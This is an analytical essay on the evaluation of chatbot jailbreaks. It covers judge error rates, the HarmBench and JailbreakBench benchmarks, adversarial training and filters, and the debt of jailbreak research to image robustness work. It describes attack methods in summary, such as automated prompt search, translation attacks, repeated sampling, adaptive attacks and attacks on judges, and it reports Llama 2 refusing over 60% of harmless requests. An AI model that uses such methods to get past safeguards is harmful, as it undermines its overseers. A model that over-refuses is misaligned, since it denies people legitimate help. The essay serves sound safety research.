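### Harm and the stand-in score

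With jailbreaks, a judge's verdict replaces the correct label, and researchers disagree about what the judge should look for. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, so a harmful program full of bugs would count. This separates a model's safety training from its ability. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) measures how much useful information the reply contains, which is closer to the harm an attacker could do. It also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so willing but useless answers are common.

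The requests used to test jailbreaks may not be harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One request treated as forbidden was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. The earlier comparison had reported success rates above 80% for that category on two OpenAI models, but an answer to an allowed request should not count as a successful jailbreak.

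The jailbreak version replaces the classification loss with a stand-in score, such as the probability that the reply opens in a compliant way. The image loss is also a stand-in for errors, but a loss below 0.69 guarantees that the label is right. A low jailbreak score doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the model could comply with a different opening. A higher score doesn't reliably mean more harm either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares automated judges with human ones, people's ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat as the attacks progressed.

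Finally, the outer minimization in the image formula penalizes a classifier that gives every photograph the same label, but in the jailbreak formula a useless chatbot that refuses every request gets a perfect score. Developers therefore have to measure usefulness separately, across everything people might ask a chatbot to do.

### How a judge's errors change the result

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and 10 succeed. The judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures, so it reports

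0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 9 + 9 = 18

Suppose 10 of 100 jailbreak attempts succeed, and the judge labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly. On average it reports 18 successes, half of them false. If a defense halves the true successes to 5, the judge reports 14, a drop of less than a quarter. If the defense stops every attack, the judge still reports 10.

Chao and colleagues measured error rates close to these. They had three experts label 200 replies to jailbreak prompts, added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and compared six judges with the experts. The last column applies each judge's error rates to the example with 10 true successes in 100 attempts:

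| Judge | Successes missed | Failures wrongly flagged | Reported successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 9.1% | 64.2% | 67 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 12.7% | 26.8% | 33 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 10.9% | 13.2% | 21 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 5.5% | 11.6% | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 10.0% | 18 |
| Llama Guard | 60.9% | 9.0% | 12 |

Llama Guard's count is closest to the true total of 10, but only because the six successes it misses partly offset the eight failures it wrongly flags. Many of the errors by HarmBench's classifier come from the added harmless examples, which were deliberately difficult, so these rates may be too high for ordinary test replies.

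A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − share of failures flagged) / (share of successes caught − share of failures flagged)

In the first example this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10. But the correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half of the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge could still report a success rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other, if it flagged 76% of successes and 16% of failures on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second.

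Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of a model's replies could make a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. When they attacked the judges directly, some judges classified every harmful reply as safe.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results. People rated 6,642 replies that four open models had given under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used automated judges did only slightly better than guessing. However, people rated only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the result applies only to difficult replies.

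By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or about 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups.) A fairly good judge could produce such a low figure if nearly all attempts failed. If only 3 attempts in 100 succeed, the judge in the first example flags 2.7 successes and 9.7 failures, so 22% of its flags are correct. One of the attacks tried up to 10,000 times per request, which gives a judge many chances to err. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest rate after correcting for false flags.

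Most researchers count a request as broken if the judge flags any attempt as harmful, so false positives accumulate with repeated attempts. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags each reply with an independent probability of 10%, ten attempts will appear to break about 65% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Combining several judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes.

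Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight attacks on three open models and found that the choice of judge could reverse the attacks' ranking. An attack based on translation succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, but in just four when a language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues checked 50 replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

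The number of attempts mattered too. One attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings, then trailed it by 50 when each could produce at most five replies per request. (The change also left the first attack with one line of search instead of five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.)

Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating the unaltered request. They sent each of 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, and the judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% against the same model, also with about 50 attempts, and most methods stayed below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of a method's reported success can come from the number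 of attempts.

### Fixed rules for jailbreak tests

RobustBench makes image results comparable by fixing the data, the limit ε and the attacks. It also excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimization for every input, because standard attacks test them badly. In early 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench tried to standardize jailbreak tests in a similar way. Mazeika and colleagues, who made HarmBench, had found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers. Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench's leaderboard on RobustBench's code, and five of them had worked on RobustBench.

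| | RobustBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Standard photographs | 510 harmful requests, 110 of them with an image | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics |
| Limit on changes | Fixed ε | No common limit | Prompts of any length |
| Attacks | The same four for every entry, plus outside corrections | 18 methods at launch | Any method that people submit |
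| Sign of success | Wrong label | Verdict of a trained classifier, or a text match for copyright | Verdict of Llama 3 |
| Model's replies | One label | Most likely token each time, 512 tokens | Most likely token each time, 150 tokens by default |

Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of replies because changing it could move success rates by up to 30% under older judges. They also reserved 410 requests for final tests and barred researchers from tuning attacks or defenses on them. They chose a judge by testing candidates on difficult cases, such as replies that begin with a refusal and then comply. For the 100 copyright requests, a program checks whether the reply contains the protected text, which is the closest equivalent in either benchmark to an image's true label.

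Chao and colleagues left the attacks open so that people could adapt them to each defense. They forbid using the benchmark's judge to develop an attack, because searching for high scores from it would also find its mistakes. Their 100 harmless requests show whether a defense blocks whole topics. For example, one harmful request asks for a plan for a fake charity, while the matching harmless request asks which businesses have misused donations.

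On HarmBench, no attack worked well against all 33 models and no model withstood all 18 attacks. Within a model family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Separate papers with different tests could not have established either result.

The rules also leave out the randomness with which people normally use chatbots. Both benchmarks have the model choose its most likely token every time, so a prompt always gets the same reply. With randomness, a model that refuses once may comply later. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times, with an ordinary amount of randomness. The language model judge found at least one harmful reply to half of the requests. A test with one fixed reply would have missed most of these.

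Jailbreak results also go out of date much faster than image results. According to *VanillaBench*, RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in 2026, and its entry for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 method can still be compared with new ones. JailbreakBench launched with two GPT models and two open models that are now several generations old. A popular handwritten jailbreak succeeded on 90% of requests against Vicuna, one of the open models, and on none against the GPT models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so well known. A low success rate may mean only that the developer has seen the attack.

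One remedy is to retest old attacks automatically. At ICML's *Oral 3F AI Safety & Jailbreaks* session in July 2026, Fang and colleagues presented Jailbreak Foundry, which uses AI agents to turn published jailbreak papers into working code. They ran 30 attacks on 10 models with the same requests and the same judge. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were within 0.26 percentage points of the published ones. That average could hide large errors, because an attack that came out 20 points too high would cancel one 20 points too low. The testers also don't control the judge, GPT-4o, which is a commercial model.

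### Adversarial training and filters

Mazeika and colleagues also used HarmBench to try adversarial training on a chatbot. The inner maximization took about 20 minutes per request on a model with 7 billion parameters, so attacking eight requests from scratch at each of 500 training steps would have taken more than 1,300 hours on one processor. Instead, they kept a pool of 180 attacks, improved eight of them slightly at each step, and restarted a fifth of the pool every 50 steps. Training took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours.

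If p is the probability that the attacked model gives the compliant text the attacker wants, and r is the probability that it gives a set refusal, each step lowers

−log(1 − p) − log(r) + the ordinary training loss

The first two terms move the model from complying to refusing. The last term keeps it useful on ordinary requests, which the plain min-max formula would not do.

After training, the attack used in training succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with about 31% against two Llama 2 models. But the training helped less against attacks unlike that one, and both Llama 2 models were more robust on average across all the attacks. The model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, while a comparable model scored 6.5.

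A filter around a chatbot has an advantage over image defenses because it can read both the request and the reply and judge what they mean. As Schwinn and colleagues explain, a detector for adversarial images had to look for faint patterns in the pixels, and the classifier's output was only a label. They describe the results of chatbot filters as strong.

How well a filter works depends on the attack. Chao and colleagues took attacks that had worked on unprotected models and replayed them against protected ones. One attack succeeded 89% of the time against Vicuna alone, 88% with a perplexity filter, 68% with SmoothLLM, and 24% with the filter that deletes tokens and checks each shortened prompt. Nobody had adapted the attack to these defenses, so the true success rates could be higher.

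A filter can also look better than it is if it resembles the judge. Suppose the filter and the judge both detect the same nine of ten harmful replies. The filter blocks those nine, the judge misses the tenth, and the tester reports that no attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues warn that such overlap can give a defense a nearly perfect score.

Making a model more robust can also make it refuse many more harmless requests. Llama 2 withstood three of JailbreakBench's four original attacks almost completely, but it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. Vicuna refused only 9% and was much easier to attack. Some of the harmless requests are borderline, so a few refusals may be reasonable. The filters added few refusals. JailbreakBench flags a model only if it refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, and Llama 2 is well below that threshold.

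More recent results are mixed. At the same ICML session in 2026, Hou and colleagues reported attacks on commercial image-editing models that succeeded up to 80.9% of the time against Nano Banana Pro and 70.1% against GPT-Image-1.5. Their defense made weakly protected models about as safe as commercial ones, a low standard given those success rates. Another paper at the session found that some of a language model's internal warning signals stay active even when a jailbreak succeeds. Using those signals to detect attacks worked about as well as other methods and required no extra training. Rando and colleagues had already urged caution about defenses that read a model's internal state, because similar detectors for adversarial images seemed effective until someone designed attacks against them.

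### Harder problems or better ones

Rando and colleagues argue that the field has moved to problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate, before solving the simpler image problem. Image researchers could derive adversarial training and certified bounds from a precise statement of the attack. Most chatbot defenses train the model against known attacks, add a filter or randomly alter the prompt, and nobody can prove how much security they provide. Tests on commercial models are also hard to repeat.

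The argument fits jailbreaks well but is weaker for prompt injection, one of the five other areas they examine. They list success as hard to define there too, but acknowledge that an attacker's aim is often clear. If the aim is to make an assistant send an email, a program can check whether it did. The problem remains hard to solve because the attacker can still write almost anything, but checking whether an attack succeeded doesn't require judging harm.

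The claim in their subtitle is also stronger than their evidence. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, and say that the worst case has barely improved. If a developer cuts an attack's chance of success from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 per attempt, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The model isn't secure, but the attacker now needs about a hundred times as many attempts, which gives a developer who watches for repeated attempts more time to stop them. That is progress against some attackers, though not against one with unlimited attempts.

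Schwinn and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis and propose smaller problems whose answers anyone can check. Researchers could study one narrow harm at a time, such as the use of slurs, which a program can detect more reliably than harm in general. They could also train a model to reveal a secret key only in response to a particular hidden input. The tester would know that a successful input exists, so a failed attack would show that the search was too weak. This would restore the check that image researchers got by removing the limit on the perturbation. Schwinn and colleagues also want more work on open models, shared leaderboards, and access to versions of commercial models that are guaranteed to stay fixed for a set period.

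They themselves raise the main objection, which is that a defense could do well on a small problem and fail in use, as image defenses built for small pixel changes failed under simple changes of color. People found some of the most effective jailbreaks by trying things on real chatbots, and a test with a hidden key would not have revealed them. The proposal is better suited to comparing search methods than to deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release.

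One of their predictions has already failed. They expected that outside researchers, who had broken published defenses for image models, would rarely do the same for language models because the work would cost too much. Later in 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that retesting with adaptive attacks broke many claimed defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The cost may still keep smaller groups from doing such work.

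Biggio ended his 2025 keynote by contrasting clear toy problems with realistic but ill-defined ones. He attributed the vagueness to the lack of a clear definition of alignment. But his advice differed from that of Schwinn and colleagues. He considered it hard to secure a model in isolation and called for more research on making whole systems resilient, especially now that companies are deploying agents.

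The reply to all three is that studying more realistic attackers is an improvement. Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attackers no longer applies, because a threat model that allows unlimited text describes jailbreakers accurately. Rando and colleagues present this view fairly and suggest that researchers may have chosen to face the whole problem. They still think papers should state whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding, because a vague measure of harm may be enough for the first aim but not for the second.

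The reply is right about the attacker, but it doesn't justify a vague measure of success. Most of the realism comes from letting the attacker write anything, and that doesn't require asking a judge what counts as harm, which causes most of the trouble with measurement. In HarmBench's copyright requests, the attacker can write anything and a program can check the result. The same is true of tests of whether an injected instruction makes an agent send a particular message. Such tests cover only some of the harms that developers worry about, and realistic environments for agents take a lot of work to build and extend.

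## How far the teaching shaped jailbreak research

Several of the people who built the jailbreak benchmarks, and several of the critics, had worked on image classifiers first. One explanation is that the teaching succeeded. Students learned about threat models, optimization and attack-then-defend from work on images, then applied all of it to chatbots. (Attack-then-defend is the research pattern in which people answer each defense with a new attack and each attack with a new defense.)

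The weakest version of the claim that teaching shaped jailbreak research is that the field shares vocabulary with adversarial robustness, such as "white-box attack". A stronger version is that jailbreak researchers use techniques and tests designed for images. The strongest is that they learned these methods from lectures or notes and would have worked differently without them. They could instead have learned them from a doctoral adviser, from papers, or from computer security, where many of the ideas began.

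### Researchers who moved from images to chatbots

Kolter himself moved into jailbreak research. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented an automated search for jailbreaks that also worked on commercial chatbots. Its six authors included Kolter and Andy Zou, a doctoral student at his university. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, their methods resembled ones that Matt Fredrikson, another author, had used on image classifiers in 2020. Kolter presented the work at an ICML workshop on adversarial machine learning, to people who knew the image attacks.

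In his December 2023 talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) joked that he had thought he was "finally out" of adversarial attacks. He borrowed Mądry's idea of non-robust features to explain why an attack developed on one chatbot also works on others. He hypothesized that chatbots trained on similar text learn the same patterns, which help them predict text but mean nothing to people.

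Eric Wong trained with both 2018 presenters. According to the University of Pennsylvania, he wrote his thesis on adversarial examples under Kolter and then worked under Mądry at MIT. In *The Reliability Stack for Machine Learning*, a research statement from his MIT years, Wong describes an "arms race" in which attackers have the easier job because a single adversarial example can break a model. He wanted to bypass the race by proving that networks were robust. At Pennsylvania, he later helped design SmoothLLM, which has no such proof of robustness.

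Alex Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), has three chapters on small perturbations, four on differences between training data and real data, and three on jailbreaks. Kolter and Wong served on the thesis committee, and Robey later joined Kolter's group as a postdoctoral researcher.

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr had become known partly for breaking image defenses. In his talk *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini asked whether "adversarial techniques" could test alignment. He also co-wrote that year's jailbreak paper with five others. In *Florian Tramer*, a first-person profile from the Foresight Institute, Tramèr says he now studies the worst-case behavior of language models "from an adversarial perspective".

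In EPFL's *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko says he is excited that his thesis, which dealt partly with how to test neural networks against small perturbations, "led to the subsequent research on LLMs". In that research, he and two colleagues designed adaptive attacks for particular chatbots and succeeded on all 50 of their test requests against more than a dozen models, including one that Mazeika and colleagues had trained adversarially for HarmBench. Andriushchenko's team concluded that reusing existing attacks without adapting them makes chatbots look more robust than they are. Carlini had taught the same thing about image defenses in 2019.

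In the slides for a talk, Andriushchenko (2025) compares language models with image classifiers, as many courses do. One slide shows a model that labels a picture "cat" with 92% confidence and, after a tiny change, "vending machine" with 99%. On the next slide, he says that the safety guardrails of language models are "also brittle". He lists RobustBench and JailbreakBench side by side among the benchmarks he has worked on.

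Xinyun Chen's lectures also moved from image attacks to language models. Chen taught *Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* at the CVPR conference in 2021. Two years later, Chen's *Adversarial Learning Meets Large Language Models* reused nearly twenty of those slides, including the panda example, FGSM, PGD and transfer between models.

Some of the new slides in 2023 applied the worst-case view to school math problems. Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to problems that language models could usually solve, and counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right with every kind of added sentence. Accuracy by that measure was below 27%, but it improved when the prompt included worked examples that also contained irrelevant sentences. Chen called this adversarial "training", with the quotation marks because the model's parameters did not change. The talk ended with the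 point that language models share some weaknesses with earlier models and also have new ones.

These careers are good evidence that methods moved from images to chatbots, because the same people used adaptive attacks and public leaderboards for both. They are weaker evidence of the teaching's influence. Carlini was already breaking defenses before Kolter and Mądry gave their tutorial, and he helped write the testing guide that others learned from. Wong learned from Kolter over several years as a doctoral student, which is very different from watching a lecture or working through a notebook. Andriushchenko credits his own thesis research and doesn't mention a course.

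The cases are also not fully independent, because Wong, Robey, Tramèr and Andriushchenko all worked together on JailbreakBench. And because the list includes only people who changed subjects, we can't tell from it how many jailbreak researchers never studied images.

### A seminar talk and a learner's notes

Work by people who were learning the subject bears more directly on whether the teaching shaped jailbreak research. In November 2024, Nirav Diwan and Zhuowen Yuan gave a seminar talk, *Jailbreaking of LLMs*, that arranged the attacks by white-, gray- and black-box access, the order that teachers of image robustness use. Only one of their 71 slides lists defenses, but they had said at the start that they would focus on automated attacks.

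The two lectures share the term "gray-box" but use it for different attackers. Diwan and Yuan's attacker can see the probabilities that a chatbot assigns to tokens but can't compute gradients. Biggio and Roli's knows which features a classifier uses and trains a substitute for it. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are older than both fields, and software testers use them too, so their use in a talk on jailbreaks is weak evidence of where the speakers learned them.

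Diwan and Yuan counted about 3,500 papers on jailbreaks or other attacks on language models in 2024 up to that point. The count comes from a keyword search, so it probably includes papers that only touch on the subject. If Kolter, Wong, Robey, Carlini, Tramèr, Andriushchenko and Chen had each written ten of the papers, they would account for only about 2% of the total. They may have influenced many of the others, but their careers aren't evidence of that.

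The blogger Vaudano's notes on one of Carlini's lectures are a rare record of what a learner took from it. He reasons that a language model is a kind of classifier, and since classifiers have adversarial examples, language models have them too. The lecture passed on to him the image researchers' way of seeing the problem. But he is one person, and learning an idea doesn't mean using it in research.

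Evidence from interviews, careers and slides leaves the claim about teaching plausible but unproven. A survey that asked jailbreak researchers where they first learned to test a defense, and whether they had studied images before, would be better evidence. A citation study would help less, because papers usually cite other papers even when the writer learned the method from a lecture. Diwan and Yuan, for example, credit FGSM and PGD to the papers that introduced them. Citation counts would therefore show the influence of image research but miss much of the influence of its teaching.

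### Other origins of jailbreak research

People would have discovered jailbreaks without image research. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users tried to talk it out of its refusals and shared what worked. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that others had found jailbreaks before them, and say that those took a lot of manual effort to design. On a 2023 slide, Carlini asks whether attacking aligned models hasn't been done already. Xinyun Chen's talk took its prompt injection example from a Twitter user's post and its image attack examples from papers. Image researchers mainly added automation and a stricter idea of testing.

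AI companies had also begun looking for harmful replies before ChatGPT's release. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which people attacked language models by hand, a practice called red teaming. The same year, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind automated the job by having one language model write test questions for another. PAIR, in which one language model writes and revises prompts for another, is closer to that work than to PGD. Two of PAIR's designers, Robey and Wong, had come from image robustness, so a researcher's background doesn't reliably show where a method came from.

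Computer security is another source, and the one that most complicates the claim. The people who named prompt injection and founded SIGSEC drew on ordinary software security. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk given to alignment researchers around 2024, Carlini introduces himself as "a computer security person". Biggio and Roli described the arms race between spammers and filters long before there were attacks on chatbots. Image and jailbreak researchers may therefore share the attack-then-defend approach because both took it from security. If so, courses on images were only one of the ways it spread.

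Kolter and Fredrikson helped found Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and protects them from attacks. It brought together image research and hands-on experimentation. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* (2026), Fredrikson says that the company grew out of more than a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon. It also runs contests in which the public tries to break AI models for prizes. The contests' online community has about 15,000 members. Such people do not need a course on PGD to find a jailbreak, and one of the best-known competitors is a lawyer.

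The company's automated attacker also depends on skilled people. Kolter explains that models need special training to be good at red teaming, and that this training takes a lot of data from such people. By mid-2026 the automated attacker was beating human contestants, though Fredrikson says this held for a fixed amount of time and a particular set of tasks, and he would not yet call it superhuman. Kolter and Fredrikson have a product to sell, but if the result holds up, it weakens the observation by Rando and colleagues that people find the best jailbreaks. Unlike PGD, which needs only a gradient, the automated attacker seems to have overtaken people partly by learning from them.

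### The complaint about attack-then-defend

If image research did pass on its habits, they may have been bad ones. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers are very good at finding attacks in new settings while work on defenses has stalled. They write that after a decade the field seems no closer to securing AI applications "beyond additional training". Researchers who need to publish soon have an obvious reason to work on attacks, because an attack only has to succeed against the models in one paper, while a defense has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

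Carlini, who has broken more image defenses than almost anyone, told the alignment researchers that his talk was a "cautionary tale". He said people had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and had made very limited progress on a problem that any five-year-old can solve. He showed a graph in which the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose steadily until 2020 and then leveled off. If the earlier trend had continued, accuracy would have been around 90% by the time of the talk. Robey similarly told Communications of the ACM in October 2025 that there had been no major breakthrough in five years.

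These judgments are a little harsh, since the best robust error on CIFAR-10 has more than halved since 2018, partly because of extra data and bigger networks. Still, a classifier that an attacker can fool on a quarter of photographs is not secure. Kolter judged progress by whether anyone would use the defenses, and in his 2023 talk he said that image defenses lower a model's ordinary performance so much that nobody accepts the tradeoff.

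Carlini also demonstrated how badly designers still tested their defenses. He took a defense from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Its classifier was 92% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, but accuracy rose to 100% on the photographs tested under the designers' own attack. An attack that makes a classifier more accurate is obviously faulty, so Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction along the gradient, and accuracy fell to 5%.

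A check in the testing guide that Carlini, Mądry and others published in 2019 should have caught this. The check is that an attack should never succeed less often when it is allowed to make larger changes. Unaltered photographs, which amount to an attack with a limit of zero, produced errors 8% of the time, while the designers' attack produced none. The designers missed this discrepancy, and apparently the reviewers did too. About five years after the guide appeared, teaching had therefore failed to establish basic checks even among people who published on image robustness. The same teaching probably had not reliably reached people working on chatbots either.

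### What the attacks achieved

The main reply is that attacks exposed false claims of safety. Without the retests by Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, people might have relied on defenses that gave almost no protection. The retests also showed that adversarial training withstood attacks that broke most other defenses. Fredrikson defended the 2023 jailbreak paper on similar grounds, telling Carnegie Mellon University that learning how to mount an attack is "often the first step in developing a strong defense".

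Someone other than the designer has to test a defense. A newsletter item about the 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* points out that people who want to show that their defense is strong have an incentive to test it with weak attacks. In a 2020 blog post, Carlini wrote that designers had at least begun attacking their own defenses, but that "in almost all cases they're still not attacked correctly".

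The complaint about too many attacks also applies differently to the two fields. Image research produced far more papers proposing defenses than retesting them, so too few people were willing to check others' work. In jailbreak research, Diwan and Yuan noticed a flood of attacks, but a new attack on an undefended chatbot doesn't test a defense. Both fields could have plenty of attack papers and still too few retests of defenses.

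The difficulty of the problem probably explains more of the slow progress than the habit of attack-then-defend does, so slow progress doesn't show that the habit was a mistake. Certified defenses offer a rough comparison, because people who worked on proofs, as Wong did, deliberately left the cycle of attack and repair. Their results on CIFAR-10 are still much weaker than the best results under attack. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since fewer people worked on proofs and a proof demands more than surviving known attacks. But if the cycle had been the main obstacle, those who left it would probably have done better.

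Whether the work was worthwhile also depends on its purpose. In the talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) separated three reasons for studying attacks: to make models more robust in general, to make them withstand the worst possible attack, and to make them withstand attacks that people actually use. A paper on tiny pixel changes serves the second aim much better than the third, while studying a jailbreak that people really type into a chatbot serves the third even if it teaches researchers nothing new about neural networks.

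There is some evidence that attacks on chatbots have been useful. EPFL reports that Google DeepMind used Andriushchenko and colleagues' work in developing its language model Gemini 1.5. In the abstract of *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, an invited talk at the ICLR conference, Kolter (2025) lists robustness to jailbreaks among the areas where research is making progress. That is more hopeful than his 2023 remarks, although the abstract gives no figures. Companies also pay Gray Swan to attack their models before release, which suggests they learn from the attacks.

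The reply is weaker for jailbreaks than for images because it depends on attackers being able to tell a good defense from a bad one. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but that he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. The 2025 retests in *The Attacker Moves Second* show that people can still break many chatbot defenses, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence about a defense than a successful one.

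Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples. When someone in the audience asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, he thought it might, since an attacker has far fewer possible inputs to choose from. He worried more that someone could solve the problem and he would have no way of knowing.
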